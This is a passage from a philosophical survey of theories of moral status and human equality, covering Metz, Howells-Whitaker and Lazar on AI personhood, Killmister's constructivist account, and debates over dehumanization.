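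Metz also doesn't want to exclude people who have no one. Nel Noddings's early version of the ethic of care limits people's duties to those who respond, or would respond, to their care. Metz objects that this leaves out patients with Alzheimer's disease who can't respond at all. A theory that required actual membership of a community would leave out hermits and prisoners in solitary confinement. So Metz asks whether a being could have communal relations, even if it has none.

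For Metz, a communal relation combines identity and solidarity. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and pursue shared projects. They show solidarity when they help others for the others' sake, and feel glad or sorry about how others' lives go. Metz says this combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship. A being can be a subject of such a relation if it can do these things itself, and an object if human beings can do them towards it. Beings that can be both have full moral status, while those that can only be objects, such as dogs, have partial status. A rock has none, because nothing can make its existence better or worse for it.

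The degree of the capacity matters too, but only when the difference is large. If human beings were much more able to befriend dogs than mice, dogs would have a higher status than mice, but being slightly easier to befriend than cats would not give dogs a higher status than cats. Metz counts whatever a being could do without a change in its nature. A drunk man who is asleep therefore keeps his capacity for friendship, and someone whom everybody finds disgusting can still be an object of friendship.

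On full moral status, Metz's theory looks like a property view on which P is the capacity for friendship. A hermit who has never met anyone could still be able to think in terms of "we" and to care about a visitor, and this ability seems to belong to him as much as his rationality does. Metz calls it relational because it is a capacity for a connection with another being. But eyesight is also a capacity for a connection with other things, and it still belongs to the person who sees.

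The capacity to be an object of friendship is different because it depends partly on others. A key can lose its ability to open a door without changing, if someone changes the lock. Similarly, if human nature changed so that we could care about mice as easily as we do about dogs, the status of mice would rise even though the mice had not changed. Here Metz does have a relational account. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz replies to two critics, Andanda and Düwell, who tend to find both individualist and relational elements in every ethical tradition. His own theory seems to contain both.

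Metz uses the relational part to answer the argument from marginal cases. A woman with a profound cognitive disability might have the same internal capacities as some animal, but he thinks her status is higher because human beings are much more able to include her in a "we" and to act for her sake. His evidence is that people do far more for human beings like her than for animals. This evidence is weak, since many owners do more for their dogs than for any disabled stranger, and societies have often done very little for disabled people. Metz can reply that prejudice is only an obstacle, and that status depends on whom people could befriend if they knew all the facts. But then his evidence about how people actually behave tells us little about whom they could befriend.

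He also concludes that the woman's status is lower than that of most human beings, because she can't be a subject of friendship. He places extreme psychopaths in the same middle position, since he assumes they can't act for anyone else's sake. Many autistic people have full status on his view, because they can cooperate with others and try to benefit them. Metz considers the middle position an advantage of his theory. Kantians, he says, would give the woman no moral status, while utilitarians would give her full status along with many animals. Anyone who believes she is the equal of other human beings will see her middle position as a defect of the theory.

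Newborns seem to have only partial status too. Metz ranks them above late-stage foetuses because they cry, look people in the eye and have desires, which makes it easier to care for them, but he accepts that they can't yet be subjects of friendship. If he raised their status on the grounds that they will become subjects without any change in their nature, he would have to do the same for embryos, which he believes have no moral status. He appeals to capacity rather than potential because he believes that early abortion is permissible and infanticide is wrong. A sleeping man has already developed a capacity for friendship, while newborns and embryos have not. But if undeveloped capacities count as well, newborns and embryos both have one.

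Kai Horsthemke has accused Metz of speciesism and of putting human beings at the centre of morality. Metz (2017) answers both criticisms in *How to Ground Animal Rights on African Values*. The charge of speciesism doesn't quite fit, since a friendly Martian could have full moral status. But Metz's view does put human beings at the centre, because moral status always depends on whether a being can have communal relations with them. Metz considers intelligent aliens who could befriend one another but not us. He says he would have more reason to rescue an alien who could befriend us, and suggests that this alien may have a higher status. But the unfriendly aliens could use the same reasoning to rank human beings below themselves. Unless Metz can explain why friendship with human beings is what matters, it is hard to see why his ranking would be better than theirs.

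### Citizens who feel nothing

For Metz, a being that can't be made better or worse off has no moral status. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system with no feelings at all could be a full member of society. They rely on John Rawls, who wanted to find principles of justice that people of different religions and philosophies could all accept. Rawls therefore needed a "political" conception of the person, one that takes no side in disputes about the mind or the soul. On this conception, being a full and equal member of society in questions of justice requires two "moral powers", and anyone who has both qualifies:

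- a capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them and act from them;
- a capacity for a conception of the good, which is the ability to form, revise and pursue a view of what makes one's own life worthwhile.

A person needs a sense of justice for others to rely on her to keep to fair terms, and a conception of the good to have aims that cooperating can advance.

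Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. A system could understand principles of justice and apply them to cases without feeling anything. It is less obvious that it could act *from* the principles, not merely in accordance with them. They think Rawls drew this distinction because he worried about citizens who obey only while it suits them and defect when the balance of power shifts. If so, citizens need a stable disposition to keep to fair terms even when breaking them would benefit them, and a system could have this without feelings. Researchers could test for it by comparing how the system behaves when it is in the majority in a vote and when it is in the minority, though a clever system might realise it was being tested.

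Rawls would say that an artist who devotes herself to her work without caring whether she is happy still has a conception of the good. He also thought that wanting something more intensely does not give a person a stronger claim to it. A system whose aim was scientific discovery could use an income to buy computing power and would benefit from freedom to choose its occupation.

An obvious objection is that nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. A spreadsheet, for example, doesn't benefit when it shows a profit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar reply that this objection assumes a contested theory of welfare, which a political conception of the person has to avoid. They add that Rawls based citizens' claims on their ability to set their own ends, not on their welfare. However, their example of the artist supports their reply less than they suggest. The artist doesn't aim at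 happiness, but a bad review may still hurt her, and someone could think that her work matters to her only because she can feel such things.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar then ask what feeling would add to cooperation. Suppose that systems without feelings work alongside people, keep strictly to fair terms and help to produce a surplus. The people then keep all of it, on the grounds that the systems aren't sentient. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think that nobody could justify this to the systems, which would have to contribute without ever receiving a share. But a tractor also helps to produce a harvest, and a farmer doesn't cheat it by keeping the whole crop. The systems differ from the tractor because they can argue for a share, which makes the refusal harder to defend. This doesn't settle whether they have a claim of their own, which is what the two sides disagree about.

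In another example, a system that already has both powers becomes about as sentient as a shrimp, and nothing else about it changes. If persons had to be sentient, this change would raise it from the status of a chair to that of a citizen. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar find this wildly disproportionate. But a small change can have a large effect when everything else is already in place, as when someone strikes a match in a room full of gas. Anyone who thinks that nothing can matter to a being without feelings would also deny that the change is small.

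They don't claim that any existing system is a person. They think current language models understand morality much better than they act on it, and that a person must be able to keep commitments over a whole life. They also don't think artificial persons should simply receive the same rights as human beings. For example, if a system could copy itself a thousand times before an election and merge the copies afterwards, it would be unclear how many votes it should get.

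Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, unlike Brandom, don't make the standing of these systems depend on recognition. They reject any account on which people could choose to ignore beings with the relevant properties, because a being with the two powers has a claim to respect, whatever others decide. Their view is therefore also a property view, with P as the capacity to cooperate on fair terms. The practice of cooperation explains why P matters, but a being can have P before anyone has cooperated with it.

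Rawls said that children qualify because they need only have the capacity, even if they haven't developed it yet. This is an appeal to potential, and Feinberg's example of the potential president is a problem for it too. Rawls put off any full discussion of people who will never have the two powers, and Kittay and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum have criticised him for this. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar note the criticism but don't try to answer it. They say only that decisions in hard cases at least make sense in light of what the powers are for.

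Their own argument against grading persons by sentience creates a difficulty here. They call it "ghastly" to treat a man who feels pleasure and pain only faintly as less than a full person. It seems just as ghastly to treat a woman that way because she can't understand principles of justice. Yet if the powers are necessary as well as sufficient for full membership in society, she would not be a full member, while a machine that felt nothing could be.

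Howells-Whitaker and Lazar could avoid this result by giving up Rawls's claim that the powers are necessary. Their case for artificial persons requires only that the powers are sufficient. The woman could then be an equal member of society, but the basis would have to be something other than her ability to cooperate.

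## Status conferred by a community

Suzy Killmister, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Constructing Moral Equality* (2022) that human beings are moral equals because they have conferred this status on one another. On this view, a community might make a woman with a severe cognitive disability an equal without finding any ability that she shares with its other members. By moral equality Killmister means that everyone has equal worth and the same basic rights, and that everyone's interests count the same. She writes for people who already believe in moral equality but see how hard it is to defend, and doesn't try to convert those who reject it. She claims only that her account has fewer unwelcome implications than the property view.

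### Exclusion and natural inequality

Killmister finds two problems with the property view, and they resemble McMahan's separation and equality problems. One is that the view excludes some human beings. The property that makes people equals has to be important enough to explain their equality and common enough for all of them to have it. Autonomy is important, but newborns lack it. Everyone has human DNA, but the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom she quotes, thinks this does little or nothing to make equality intelligible. Killmister argues that the better a property explains equality, the less likely it is that everyone has it.

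The other problem, natural inequality, would remain even if every human had the property. Rationality comes in degrees, so if it explains why humans have a higher status than mice, more rational humans should presumably have a higher status than less rational ones.

Philosophers who want to avoid this usually appeal to what John Rawls called a range property, such as being in Ohio. Columbus is in the middle of the state and Cincinnati is on its edge, but both are equally in Ohio. Being a person is a range property too if, as some personists hold, it requires only reaching a threshold of rationality.

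Killmister replies that this describes what a basis for equality would have to be like, but doesn't show that rationality is like that. If rationality were scored from 0 to 100, with the threshold at 50, a defender of the threshold would have to explain why the difference between 51 and 99 doesn't affect someone's status when the difference between 49 and 51 affects it enormously. The border of Ohio doesn't raise this problem, because people decided where to put it.

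*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* distinguishes an objection to ignoring variations above the threshold from an objection to the choice of threshold. Many philosophers answer the second by saying that the threshold is merely vague. The paper rejects this answer because, even if vagueness left some cases undecided, there would still have to be a reason for those cases to lie around 50 rather than around 30. It argues that a threshold can mark only a moderate change in status, and that large differences depend mainly on how far a being is from the threshold. It concludes that nobody can consistently hold both that all persons are equal and that they are far superior to animals.

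Another way to solve the problem of natural inequality is to base equality on a morally significant property that doesn't come in degrees, since everyone who has it has it equally. *Binary Properties as the Basis of Equality* (2024) defends this strategy against its critics. The property must still be one that all human beings share, and it must matter enough. Being alive, for example, is all-or-nothing, but it doesn't seem to matter enough, since bacteria are alive too.

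### The eligible voter

Killmister thinks both problems arise because defenders of the property view treat moral equals as a natural kind, a group that is already distinct in nature. A threshold on a sliding scale is a poor way to separate natural kinds, but people often use thresholds to create social kinds. In many countries, for example, citizens can vote from the age of eighteen, although they don't suddenly become wiser on that birthday. Lawmakers had reasons for choosing an age near eighteen, but it was their decision that created the boundary between voters and non-voters.

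Two sorts of rules maintain a social kind. Constitutive rules determine who belongs to it. Voters, for example, might be all citizens aged eighteen or over. Deontological rules determine what members may do and how others must treat them. Each voter may cast one vote, for instance, and officials must count it. Killmister (2024), in *A Metaphysics of Dehumanization*, illustrates the power of such rules with an example in the spirit of the philosopher John Searle. A stone wall physically blocks people, while a boundary stops them only because they recognise that they may not cross it.

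Once the category of eligible voters exists, many differences between its members stop mattering. A professor of politics and someone who can't name the prime minister have one vote each. Being an eligible voter is therefore a range property, but nobody has to find a natural fact that makes eighteen the right voting age.

Killmister thinks "human" is a social kind too. Its members are everyone whom people take to belong to the species *Homo sapiens*, and membership brings moral equality, among other things. On this view, a woman with a profound cognitive disability is as much a member as her doctor. Killmister compares the distinction between *Homo sapiens* and "human" to the one many feminists draw between "female", a biological category, and "woman", a social category with its own roles and expectations.

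The biological and social categories can have different members. A human fetus belongs to the species, but Killmister says that people typically don't regard it as human when they decide who is owed what. Opponents of abortion would reject this example, though on her account their campaign is partly an attempt to change the constitutive rule. A community could also change the rule to admit animals or even AI systems.

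Waldron objects that a community still needs some reason to confer equality on these beings and not on others. Killmister agrees but denies that the reason must be a property every member has. For example, eighteen-year-olds are typically mature enough to vote, and this can justify giving the vote to all of them, including the immature ones. The consequences of drawing the line elsewhere also count, and Killmister thinks that any attempt to separate equals from non-equals within the human species would almost certainly end in tragedy. Capacities can still help explain what the conferred status includes. A right to education makes sense, for instance, because human beings can usually reason.

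In a conference abstract, Rogers (2026) criticises defences of equality that appeal to the evils of denying it, because they make the case for equality contingent. If a society could rank its members without terrible results, such a defence would give it no reason to stop. This is a good objection to Killmister's argument about tragedy, though she also thinks that living as equals is good in itself. Rogers adds that these defences are too vague about what people are committing themselves to. That is less of a problem for Killmister, who can point to the rights listed in human rights treaties.

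### Evidence that the kind exists

Killmister still has to show that people have constructed a social kind that makes all human beings equals. Her main evidence is human rights practice. The preamble to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights recognises the equal rights of "all members of the human family". Matthew Weinert, a scholar of international relations whom she cites, argues that documents like this and institutions like the International Criminal Court make people subjects with equal dignity in international law. The historian Samuel Moyn criticises the human rights movement for abandoning equality of distribution, but even he accepts that it helped make equality of status a global norm.

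She also points out that people rarely openly deny that human beings are equal. Opponents of the Black Lives Matter movement in the United States mostly said that all lives matter, not that Black lives matter less. Killmister recognizes that racial discrimination is pervasive, and in 2022 she explained it as a conflict between social kinds. The norms attached to race and gender rank people, while those attached to being human make them equals. Black sanitation workers on strike in Memphis in 1968 carried signs that read "I am a man". Killmister thinks the signs would have made little sense if being human did not already entail being an equal.

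This is good evidence of a public norm of equality. It is weaker evidence of what people privately believe, since someone may say "all lives matter" only to keep his job. But a norm can exist without everyone's sincere agreement, as speed limits do. The evidence also doesn't show that the norm is the only source of equality. A humanist would expect the strikers to carry the same signs, because he thinks they were stating a truth that the city ignored.

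Most people who say that human beings are equal believe they are reporting a fact and would deny that they are conferring a status. Killmister borrows the term "covert construction" from the philosopher Ron Mallon for cases in which people create a status while believing it is natural. Searle's example is a king whose subjects obey him because they believe God anointed him. The belief may be false, but he is king as long as they recognise his authority. Similarly, a politician who declares that all human beings are born equal helps to give them that status even if she is wrong about where it comes from.

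It is hard to predict what would happen if everyone noticed that moral status is conferred by a community. People keep using banknotes even though they know the notes are valuable only because others accept them. But a king may lose his throne when his subjects stop believing in divine right. Killmister thinks it is more dangerous to keep claiming that moral status has a natural basis, because philosophers who insist on one and can't explain it help those who deny equality.

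### What conferral adds

Killmister is agnostic about whether natural properties can give a being moral claims. A woman who can feel pain may have a claim not to be hurt, whatever her community thinks of her. The conferred status is added to any such claims, and Killmister says it "levels up" all human beings. If the social kind disappeared, people would lose the conferred status but keep any rights they had without it. Her account is therefore compatible with a property view of why anyone has moral status at all, but it offers a rival explanation of what makes human beings equals.

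However, adding the same thing to unequal claims doesn't make them equal. If a professor has stronger natural claims than a woman with a cognitive disability, he will still have stronger claims after both receive the same rights, just as giving everyone a thousand dollars leaves the rich richer than the poor. The example of voting suggests a different picture, because election law ignores differences in wisdom instead of adding one vote to the influence that each citizen deserves for hers.

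On this picture, the norms of the human would require people to ignore differences in one another's natural claims. But if the professor really had a stronger claim, it is unclear how a convention could cancel it. Killmister avoids this difficulty if the conferred rights are at least as strong as anyone's natural claims, because they could then raise everyone to the same level without lowering anyone. Her agnosticism leaves open whether they are that strong.

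### Whether a community could take equality away

A community that confers equality can presumably withdraw it. Killmister concedes this, but she thinks social kinds can be very stable. Money would stop working if people stopped accepting it, but this is unlikely because so many institutions depend on it. She thinks human rights institutions support equality in the same way, though less firmly, and that the norms protect some groups better than others. She concludes that equality is a precious and unfinished achievement that people have to defend.

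The comparison with money makes the loss of equality seem less likely, but not less serious. A woman whose community stopped treating her as an equal would say that it had wronged her, whereas the collapse of a currency does not wrong the money itself. Whether Killmister can agree with her depends on what gives a conferred status its moral force.

Killmister sometimes treats fragility as an advantage. In *Contours of Dignity* (2020), she requires any theory of dignity to explain how dignity can be damaged or lost. Zylberman (2025), in *Dignity and Rights*, illustrates the reasoning with a diamond that magic protects from every thief. Its owner would be foolish to hire guards, and if nothing could damage our dignity, it might seem just as foolish to worry about protecting it.

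In a review of *Contours of Dignity*, Rozeboom (2021) questions whether a theory should assume from the start that all dignity is fragile. Others can violate a person's dignity and leave it intact, and people often appeal to dignity because they think it survives any treatment. This seems right. Even if a torturer can't lower his prisoner's status, she needs protection because he hurts her, and her undiminished status helps to explain why what he does is so wrong.

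### Kinship and speciesism

Killmister also concedes that there is something speciesist about making all human beings equals and leaving out all other animals. She defends this view by comparing it to kinship. Anthropologists generally regard kinship as a social construct, because societies differ over who counts as kin. Yet people can owe special care to their kin. A man might do almost anything for his parents without thinking that they are better than other people or that other people are expendable. Killmister thinks human beings could have a special status for one another in the same way. She adds that her account allows animals to be as naturally significant as we are, or even our moral superiors.

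Kinship is a good reason to give someone extra help, but it doesn't weaken anyone else's protection against harm. A daughter may rescue her father before a stranger, but she may not take the stranger's kidney to save her father. So the comparison with kinship could justify feeding hungry children before hungry dolphins, but not infecting chimpanzees with a disease to find a cure for humans. Killmister doesn't have to defend such experiments, since her account leaves animals with whatever natural claims they have. But she doesn't say how strong those claims are, so deciding whether to allow the experiments requires another theory.

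Kinship also gives special reasons only to kin. If human equality works the same way, McMahan's Martian has no such reason to treat a human infant as an equal.

Rozeboom raises a different problem, that the species boundary may be arbitrary even if a special status for human beings does animals no harm. Rozeboom suggests justifying the boundary on practical grounds, since a practice centred on the human species may be the best available way to protect all persons from monstrous abuses. The case for a voting age is similar, since a somewhat crude boundary can be safer than letting officials judge each individual.

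In reply to critics, Killmister argues that many property views are implicitly speciesist. Defenders of these views nearly always start from properties that distinguish human beings and then ask which could explain a higher status. They don't seriously consider the social cooperation of bees, the goodness of dogs or the ability of microscopic animals called tardigrades to survive extreme conditions. This criticism is fair to anyone who chose rationality because human beings have so much of it, but less fair to Bentham and Singer, who chose sentience. A tardigrade's toughness also seems to deserve admiration, but Figdor points out that admiration is not the same as moral status.

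### Dehumanization as expulsion

If being human means belonging to a social kind, people can literally remove someone from it. Killmister uses "dehumanization" for any practice that threatens a person's membership, whether or not it succeeds. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith instead defines it as believing that others have a subhuman essence beneath their human appearance. Killmister objects that a woman under torture shouldn't have to know what her torturer believes before she can say that he is dehumanizing her.

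Killmister describes three forms of dehumanization, which can overlap. In *constitutive* dehumanization, someone tries to change the rule about who belongs. A politician who says that asylum seekers are animals and not people is usually pressing others to stop applying the word "human" to them, not making a mistake about biology. People can also use words this way to make a kind more inclusive. The philosopher Amie Thomasson gives the example of a young man in 2000 who called his biological father's partner his father, although the law did not yet recognise this.

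In *corrosive* dehumanization, people weaken someone's membership by not treating her as the rules require. If shops refused one-dollar bills for long enough, those bills would stop being money, even if everyone still accepted larger ones. Killmister's examples include the United States government's argument in court that detainees at Guantánamo Bay had no human rights, and the practice of calling Tutsis "cockroaches" in Rwanda. Listeners didn't need to take the word literally to conclude that Tutsis should be treated like cockroaches.

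Corrosive dehumanization doesn't require hatred. A royal commission found that Australian care homes routinely used drugs or physical restraints to keep elderly residents immobile. According to a journalist whom Killmister quotes, some staff called residents whose mouths hung open "the Os" and those whose tongues also hung out "the Qs". The staff meant no disrespect. Killmister blames such neglect on privatisation, deregulation and insecure work, and on the indifference or incompetence of people who could have corrected it.

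These residents are in much the same position as Anderson's woman who eats from a bowl like a dog. Anderson explains why the treatment insults her. Killmister adds that, if nobody protests, such treatment gradually changes what people think they owe to everyone like her.

*Hermeneutical* dehumanization happens when a society's shared picture of human life leaves out some of its members. For example, people ask the parents of a newborn whether it is a boy or a girl, as if every human had to be one or the other. Killmister thinks this makes it harder for people who are neither to be seen as fully human.

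The philosopher Ásta holds that belonging to a social kind consists in having the powers that come with it in a particular context. Killmister thinks this ties membership too closely to treatment, because a prisoner would stop being human wherever the guards denied her human rights. On Killmister's account, the prisoner is still human as long as the wider community's rules include her, and the guards are breaking those rules. On this view, dehumanization usually takes time because the community's rules have to change first.

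Killmister also counts McMahan's writing on severe cognitive disability as corrosive, because he argues that killing people with such disabilities may be somewhat less serious than we have believed. She stresses that she isn't calling this worse than incitement to genocide. She may be right that his argument would weaken these people's standing if many accepted it, but this doesn't show the argument is unsound. Someone who argues that chimpanzees should have human rights is also trying to change the rules. To explain why one change would be an improvement and the other a disaster, Killmister has to evaluate the rules as well as describe them.

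She accepts that her account is limited because it depends on people having constructed a broadly liberating category of the human. If they had never done so, or had conferred the status on only a few, she thinks an account based on moral agency or biology would explain dehumanization better.

### Killmister's revision

In the abstract of a conference talk, Killmister (2026) wrote that she had been wrong, "at least in part", to argue in 2022 that constructing someone as human entails constructing them as a moral equal. She now explores the possibility that one mechanism gives all human beings formally equal status while other mechanisms make some of them inferior.

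In her earlier explanation of discrimination, a striker in Memphis was an equal as a human being, but the norms attached to race lowered his status. In the new one, his inferiority could already be part of how his society constructed the human.

Hermeneutical dehumanization suggests how this could happen. Imagine a society whose laws give everyone the same rights, but whose films and schoolbooks present a healthy man as the normal human being and everyone else as a flawed version of him. A disabled woman in this society would be human and have her formal rights, but people would see her as an inferior human being. "Dehumanization" in the sense of expulsion doesn't quite describe what is wrong, because nobody has expelled her. "Sub-humanization" would fit better. Killmister's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two talks from 2023 whose title mentions that word alongside dehumanization.

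The revision weakens Killmister's answer to the problem of natural inequality. On that answer, differences between voters stop mattering because the rules ignore them. But every citizen can have one vote while officials put so few polling stations in poor districts that many people there give up without voting. If the category of the human works like this, seeing the disabled woman as a fellow human being no longer guarantees seeing her as an equal. Someone who wants to persuade her society that she is an equal can appeal to its formal rules, but its films and schoolbooks also help construct the category of the human, and they support the opposite view.

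## Whether a social account can condemn an unjust practice

A disabled woman whose society gives her equal rights but looks down on her can at least appeal to its laws. A slave in ancient Athens couldn't, because the law made her someone's property, and most free people thought this was right. If a community's practices determine each person's status, the Athenians seem to have made no mistake about hers, since they gave her the status of a slave.

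### Two levels of justification

In *Constructing Moral Equality*, Killmister treats a version of this objection as the most pressing. She has to explain how a status that people invented can give anyone a moral claim, and why other invented statuses don't. Many societies, for example, have given men a status that lets them expect deference, and she doesn't want to conclude that women owe it to them.

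She borrows her answer from Katharina Nieswandt's *What Is Conventionalism about Moral Rights and Duties?* (2018). Roughly, Nieswandt holds that if the rules of a justified practice require someone to do something given a certain fact, then, when that fact holds, the person must do it because of that fact. If I promise to mow your lawn, I must mow it because I promised. Promising has to be a worthwhile practice, but this is only a background condition, as the existence of the dollar is when I owe you a hundred dollars.

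Nieswandt separates the reason for having a practice from the reasons that apply within it, to avoid an objection from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. If I had to keep my promise to you because promising benefits everybody, then breaking it would wrong everybody, including me, when in fact it wrongs you. She compares this with the offside rule in football, which exists because the game would be much less lively without it. Abby Wambach's goal against Colombia in 2015 didn't count because she was offside, even though the moment was gripping and nobody thought she had made the game dull.

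On Killmister's account, I must therefore treat you as an equal because you are human and the rules of that social kind require it. I owe this duty to you rather than to the human rights system. White supremacy also has rules, but they create no duties because the practice is unjustifiable. A white man in Memphis in 1968 might have been right that local custom entitled him to deference from his Black neighbours, but they did not owe it to him.

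This explains why the Athenian slave had no duty to obey her master, but it doesn't yet explain what he owed her. On Nieswandt's formula, a duty of this kind needs an existing practice that prescribes it, and Athens had no practice of treating slaves as equals. Nieswandt argues that if people can't live well without a certain right, every community must grant it, but she distinguishes this from saying that everyone already has the right.

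So the Athenians should have made the slave an equal, but until they did, she had no right to equality that they could violate. Their failure then looks like a failure to set up a good institution, such as a library. This brings back Scanlon's objection, because the only reason left for treating her as an equal is the value of the practice they lacked.

Killmister allows for natural claims, such as a claim not to be whipped, and Nieswandt grants that some duties may not depend on practices. But a claim against pain doesn't explain why it is wrong to own a slave even if her master treats her gently.

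### What justifies the practice

Killmister suggests two ways to justify the practice of treating all human beings as equals. She prefers to argue that living together as equals is good in itself, though she admits that this "retreats rather quickly to normative bedrock". For anyone who doubts that argument, she proposes comparing the practice's benefits, such as human rights institutions, with its harms, which may include encouraging people to think less of animals. She is optimistic about the result but doesn't take it for granted.

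The value of living as equals can't come from the practice. If it did, a patriarch could defend male privilege by pointing out that his society values hierarchy. Nieswandt accepts that a practice can be a social construction while its justification is not. This is coherent, just as people invented speed limits because driving fast past a school was already dangerous. She prefers an Aristotelian justification, on which people need certain practices to live a good human life, and societies do not construct human nature.

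It is harder to explain why the value of equality should extend to the slave. The male citizens of Athens already treated one another as political equals, and slave labour gave some of them the leisure for politics. Killmister needs a reason why their community of equals was too small. If the reason is that a larger community is always better, it would also favour admitting animals. A more natural reason is that exclusion was bad for the slave, who had a life of her own to lead. But that is the kind of fact about an individual that the property view starts from.

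Comparing benefits and harms leads to the same conclusion. Anyone who adds up the harms of slavery has to include the slave's suffering, so that suffering must matter before any practice gives it weight. Killmister can still say that the practice explains why people owe the slave equality and not merely kinder treatment, but she can't say that social practices fully explain why slavery was wrong.

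### If Hitler had won

The Slovak legal philosopher Martin Turčan (2022), in *Kritika pojmu ľudskej dôstojnosti v koncepcii Suzy Killmisterovej*, charges Killmister's earlier writings on dignity with relativism. In those writings, dignity is a status that a global community has given to all human beings. One of her examples is Nora, a young woman with a cognitive disability. Some young men persuade her to undress, photograph her and share the pictures online. Nora feels no shame, but the men have still humiliated her, because her society's standards apply to her as they would not to a stone.

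Turčan imagines that Hitler conquers the world and persuades its people that only "Aryans" have dignity. Nora would have none in that world, and Turčan asks what Killmister could say against it. Killmister requires a theory of dignity to cover every human being, but she concedes that the community that made dignity universal could change its mind. Turčan also imagines a world made up entirely of dictatorships, whose delegates meet and adopt a document on "human rights".

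He points out that Killmister calls human dignity an achievement we should be proud of. This makes sense only if a world with human rights is morally better than one without them, whatever people in either world believe. He thinks she should build this objective judgment into her theory, as some utilitarians do when they defend dignity as a useful invention.

The two-level answer comes close to what Turčan asks for. It lets Killmister say that the Nazi practice is unjustifiable and that nobody has a duty to follow its rules, which is enough to answer the charge that she must approve of whatever a community decides. It is less clear whether Nora would still have any claim to equality. A thief who takes a woman's passport wrongs her because she still has a right to it, even though she no longer has it. Similarly, if the Nazis wrong Nora by taking away her equal status, she must keep some right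 to that status, and that right can't come from the community that took the status away.

### "I am a man"

Critics of a society can often appeal to standards it already professes, without needing one from outside. The Memphis strikers did this with their placards. The city's officials could hardly deny in public that the strikers were men, or that all men were equal, and the placards made it hard to ignore that they nevertheless treated the strikers as inferiors.

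Killmister quotes the philosopher Moira Gatens on a similar conflict. In early liberal societies, marriage required a wife to obey her husband, while citizenship required people to be equals, so a woman couldn't fully be both a wife and a citizen. Gatens thinks such contradictions can be confusing and painful to live with, but may eventually weaken the norm of obedience. Protesters who say that refugees are human rely on the same kind of contradiction.

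A society can also remove a contradiction between two of its norms by giving up the better one. The Declaration of Independence states that all men are created equal, and some American defenders of slavery in the nineteenth century rejected that statement rather than give up slavery. This made their position more consistent but no less unjust. Criticism from within also requires the society to already have a suitable norm that critics can appeal to.

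### The human as a standard that changes

Karen Ng's *Humanism: A Defense* (2021) describes a form of criticism that can go beyond what a society already professes. She finds it in Karl Marx and in Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist from Martinique who wrote about colonialism. Their humanism is a method of social criticism and doesn't depend on Setiya's theory of moral status.

Marx wrote in 1844 that critics should make oppression more oppressive by making people conscious of it. Ng takes this to mean that critics should show how an injustice to a particular group also wrongs its members as human beings. A factory worker suffers under rules that apply only to workers in one period of history. But he also loses the chance to plan and direct what he does, which Marx thought was distinctive of human activity. Ng calls the systematic thwarting of such capacities dehumanization. She adds that people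 can likewise "de-animalize" an animal by preventing it from living the kind of life its species leads.

On Ng's reading, critics rely on some idea of a flourishing human life when they call an arrangement oppressive, and struggles against oppression then change that idea. Fanon knew that European colonists praised humanity while degrading Africans, but he didn't conclude the concept was worthless. He expected the struggle against colonialism to produce a "new humanism", and he thought that building a nation truly expressed its people's will only if it led to values that hold for everyone. Wearing, in *Ethics and Humanity in (Post-)Kantian Philosophy*, agrees that influential forms of humanism have ranked some human beings above others. He too would reform humanism instead of abandoning it, and give bodily vulnerability a central place.

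Ng accepts that this method is circular, since critics presuppose the concept that their struggle is supposed to develop. The circle may be harmless, since doctors also needed some idea of health before they could recognise a disease, and treating diseases has changed that idea. But medicine makes progress partly because doctors can learn from patients' bodies that they were wrong. In Ng's account, human needs and capacities have to provide this kind of correction. A slave, for example, needs rest whether or not her society recognises the need. Following Marx, Ng distinguishes human nature in general from the forms it takes in each period. People everywhere have to work on their natural surroundings to live, for instance, though they organise the work very differently.

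Defenders of slavery had their own idea of a good human life. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature and were better off with a master. Ng would ask what life is like for those at the bottom, whose experience of alienation leads them to fight the conditions that cause it. But Fanon thought that economic subjection can make colonised people internalise a sense of inferiority. A slave might therefore sincerely say that she is content. To argue that she is mistaken, a critic needs more than her present feelings. It would help to know whether people who have been free are ever willing to return to slavery.

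### Whether seeing someone as human restrains cruelty

The Memphis strikers presumably hoped that people who recognised them as men would treat them better. Kate Manne's *Humanism: A Critique* (2016) gives reasons to doubt this. Manne argues against the view that people are often cruel because they fail to see their victims as human. She calls this view "humanism", the same name as Setiya's view, but it is a claim about psychology, so Setiya could be right about what we owe human beings even if recognising them as human never made anyone kinder.

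Manne points out that only a human being can be a usurper or a traitor. In a passage from her book *Down Girl*, quoted on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, she says that someone with human capacities could also "coerce, manipulate, humiliate, or shame you". Her main example is Elliot Rodger, who committed the Isla Vista killings in California in 2014. He said he was taking revenge on women for denying him sex and love, and revenge makes sense only against someone who could have chosen differently. An essay on the Blog of the APA (2025) argues similarly that wartime sexual violence depends on seeing women as people with plans for their lives, because it aims to thwart those plans. If Manne is right, a Memphis official could have agreed with the strikers' placards and resented the strikers all the more for their insubordination.

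Aleksy Tarasenko-Struc replies in *Humanism: A Reconsideration* that people can see someone as human and as less than human at the same time. A surgeon may see her patient as a collection of organs during an operation while still believing he is a person. Rodger resented women as if they were responsible for their choices, but he also wrote that they were beasts who couldn't think rationally. One of the killers in the Rwandan genocide said that he and the others no longer saw a human being when they found a Tutsi in the swamps. Such statements are evidence of what the killers thought, though a killer also has a motive to say he didn't see his victims as people.

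In *Real Dehumanization*, Smith (2025) makes contradiction central to his theory. He thinks we automatically see other people as human, but also tend to believe supposed experts who tell us that some group isn't. In his view, people who hold both beliefs come to see the group's members as monsters, which are more disturbing than animals in the way a werewolf is more disturbing than a wolf. Smith thinks he and Manne disagree because she follows Donald Davidson in looking for interpretations that make people consistent, while he follows Sigmund Freud in expecting inconsistency. Smith's approach fits the mixed evidence about Rodger well, but it is hard to test because signs that a killer saw his victims as human don't count against it.

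Even if dehumanizing attitudes exist, recognising someone's humanity might do little to prevent cruelty. Tarasenko-Struc distinguishes two claims about this:

- The strong claim is that anyone who *fully* sees another person as human will be robustly disposed to treat her humanely.
- The modest claim is that seeing her as human to any degree creates some disposition to treat her humanely, which other motives may defeat.

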